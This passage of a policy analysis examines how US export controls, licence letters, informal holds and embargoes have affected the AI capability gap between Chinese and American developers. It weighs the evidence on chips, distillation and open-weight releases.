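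In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Its hacking ability matched that of an American model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 in a public ranking of front-end coding. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest American models at hacking. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and added that each month now represented a larger gap because models were improving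 faster.

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones is the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date a model's weights became public with the release date of the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as well on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and Tom's Hardware expects it to grow to as much as nine months.

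Chinese models have gained more in use than in ability. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models, according to The National Law Review. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and open models are often free. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

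### What a gap in months can show

The effect of a control is how much further behind Chinese developers are than they would have been without it. A gap measures only how far behind they are, and nobody can observe how far behind they would have been without the control.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to estimate what explains the size of the American lead over Chinese AI developers. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Past improvements from added computing power suggest that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Most estimates of the actual lead are close to seven months, and the institute attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation.

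This calculation can roughly estimate how much a control would widen the gap. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each adds a little over three months. Rented computing makes up 36% of ChinaTalk's total for China, so losing all of it would raise the American advantage from 16 times to about 25 times and add about two months to the gap. Losing the smuggled chips instead would add less than one month. These are averages, and a company like Moonshot that relies on foreign data centres would lose far more.

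The debate depends on how much export controls have reduced Chinese developers' computing power. By the same arithmetic, if the controls have halved the computing power these developers would otherwise have, they account for about three months of the American lead. If the controls have cut it to a quarter, they account for about six and a half months, nearly the whole lead. The rest would come from American companies' larger budgets and earlier start.

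#### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of chip controls can point out that China's models are still months behind, even though its developers are talented and known for getting a lot out of limited hardware. Smugglers can charge high prices because legal supply falls short. Huawei cannot replace Nvidia, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that its release schedule depended on access to foreign chips.

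They can also argue that the gap understates what the chip controls achieved, because Chinese developers can catch up through distillation, which those controls were never designed to block. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the argument is right and the safeguards hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months even if China's chip supply stays the same. ChinaTalk expects some distillers to find ways around the safeguards, partly because a model's code and actions remain visible even when its developer hides its reasoning.

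#### The case that they failed

Critics can argue that a lead of a few months is too little to show for four years of controls. A Chinese model that anyone can download will probably match any American model within a year. The controls also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic companies. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power after the H20 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. GLM-5.2 already runs on Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

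American companies bore much of the cost, and part of the revenue Nvidia used to earn in China now funds Huawei's next chips. The controls are not the only reason for the loss, because Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls and blocked many H200s that Washington had approved.

In the short run, the evidence favours supporters of chip controls. Chinese companies have less computing power than they want and pay more for it. It is less clear that this shortage has delayed any particular AI capability in China by more than a few months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term while China's AI industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both could happen, and whether the controls are worthwhile would then depend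 on how much Washington values the next two years compared with the following ten.

#### What the June order denied

The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 denied its stated targets much less. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, although ChinaTalk describes resellers there who supply grey-market access to Claude through foreign accounts. China AI Dispatch (2026) reported that Claude was the top choice for coding among Chinese engineers who could get it, and that forum users discussed Kimi as a replacement after the shutdown. Those discussions are weak evidence that many people switched. Anyone who had used Fable 5 through a reseller lost it for less than three weeks.

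Washington did not deny access to the same general level of ability for long either. On Raschka's index, Fable 5.1 was the first proprietary model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the original Fable 5 must have scored lower than Kimi. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The index measures general ability, however, and Fable 5 without its safeguards may still be better than Kimi at hacking, which is what worried the government.

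### Restoring access, chips and weights

How easily a government can undo a control depends as much on what it controls as on which instrument it uses.

*Hosted access.* A provider can cut off a model and restore it within hours, but a cutoff cannot recover answers that users have already received. In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times. Whatever Chinese developers learned from those answers stays in their models.

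Chip sales can resume once officials in both countries allow them, but by then buyers may have redesigned around the missing product. DeepSeek, for example, is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers who finish that work have much less reason to switch back. Many have not finished it, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Moonshot's search for data centres in Europe supports this.

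Relaxing a chip control also has permanent effects. If BIS stopped licensing H200s tomorrow, the ones already in China would keep running for years.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can take them back. Anyone can copy the file, run it on private machines and remove its safeguards, as CAISI warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The export regulations also exclude published software, so any control has to come before release.

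Even a control before release would achieve little if an equally good model is already public. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the highest-scoring American open-weight model on Raschka's index. If BIS had stopped the release, Chinese buyers could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. A control could achieve more if an American open-weight model were well ahead of every other, because the government could delay the spread of its abilities by at least the few months that competitors need to catch up.

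### The four instruments side by side

| | Published rule | Licence letter | Informal hold | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years to write, then immediate | Hours | Hours or days | Days |
| Breadth | Every exporter of the listed items | One company, sometimes all its foreign customers | Whatever the company accepts, including sales at home | A whole country or class of goods |
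| Legal check | Public text and comments, often too late to matter | Almost none | None | Congress, usually afterwards |
| Leakage | Redesigned products, renting, smuggling | Rivals' products, smuggling | Other suppliers | Other countries' exporters, smuggling |
| Ease of undoing | Slow on paper, quick in practice | One more letter | A phone call, but no deadline | Easy in law, hard in politics |
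| Cost after undoing | Confusion, lasting loss of customers | Small for Anthropic, large for Nvidia | Small for models, lost orders for chips | Lasting loss of market share |

#### Speed and breadth

Letters are the fastest binding instrument. Anthropic's users lost access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Officials can also write an embargo quickly, as Carter did within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The remote-access rule took effect immediately, but only after Chinese companies had been able to rent chips freely for years.

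Informal holds can be just as quick when a company cooperates. They can also reach further than the law does, as when OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from Americans. Letters can restrict few exporters but many recipients. The June letter applied only to Anthropic but covered every foreign person in the world. Rules treat all exporters alike but apply only to items that officials have described. Embargoes make the fewest distinctions, and the 1973 soybean ban covered even allies such as Japan.

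#### Legal checks

Published rules give outsiders the most to work with, though still not much. In May 2026, responding to a question from Senator Warren, the Comptroller General concluded that BIS's announcement that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule and should have gone to Congress, according to The National Law Review. BIS still did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and repealed it six months later.

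No court has ruled on a letter of the kind Anthropic received. Informal holds get almost no review, and Britain's testers had to rely on a news leak and a minister's lobbying. Congress restricted farm embargoes only after they had hurt grain exporters.

#### Leakage

How people get around a control depends on what it leaves available. Published thresholds led Nvidia to design new chips and Chinese companies to rent computing power. The H20 letter blocked one chip, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over the next three months. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, users could still repeat Amazon's demonstration with any of eight other models.

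An embargo is easiest to get around when other countries sell the same goods. Argentina replaced much of the grain that Carter withheld from the Soviet Union. No other country sells an equal to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so buyers in China turned to smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. An informal hold on an unreleased model is hard to get around because the developer still has the only copy, but it doesn't stop the sale of other developers' models.

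#### Undoing a control

Export letters are easier to undo than any other legal restriction. Officials withdrew the ethane, design-software and Anthropic letters within six weeks, without a court ruling. The National Law Review writes of the American off switch that "flipping it back on requires a lawsuit". That is true of the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic, which a judge blocked, but not of export letters.

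Officials can stop applying a published rule long before they repeal it, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A stay, like the one on the Affiliates Rule, is more orderly because it formally suspends the rule. An informal hold lasts until officials lift it. The hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, but a licence application can remain undecided indefinitely. The law rarely stops officials from ending an embargo. Nixon replaced the total soybean ban with quotas after five days because food prices were his only concern. Carter had tied the grain embargo to Afghanistan, and it remained until a new president ended it.

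#### The cost that remains

Embargoes and published rules both caused lasting losses. American farmers lost market share after the soybean and grain embargoes, and the suppliers in the New York Fed study had not replaced their Chinese customers three years later. The AI Diffusion Rule also confused exporters long after BIS had abandoned it.

Letters produced both the smallest and the largest losses. Anthropic's revenue kept rising after June, while Nvidia now ships few chips to China despite having licences. The difference is mostly due to the buyers. Anthropic's customers wanted Fable 5 back, and no government told them to avoid it. Nvidia's Chinese customers also wanted its chips, but their government wanted them to buy from Huawei, and the H20 letter strengthened its argument for doing so.

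Holds on models have cost little in money so far, whereas Beijing's hold on the H200 cost Nvidia sales.

Lost trust is harder to measure than lost sales. In the invented example of a European company choosing a standby supplier, one short suspension justified four years of payments. President Macron similarly warned at the G7 summit that if Washington could turn off the switch "from one day to the next", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them. A customer who takes that warning seriously can keep buying from Anthropic while keeping a copy of Kimi on its own servers, and Anthropic's revenue would not reflect this until the customer needed the copy.
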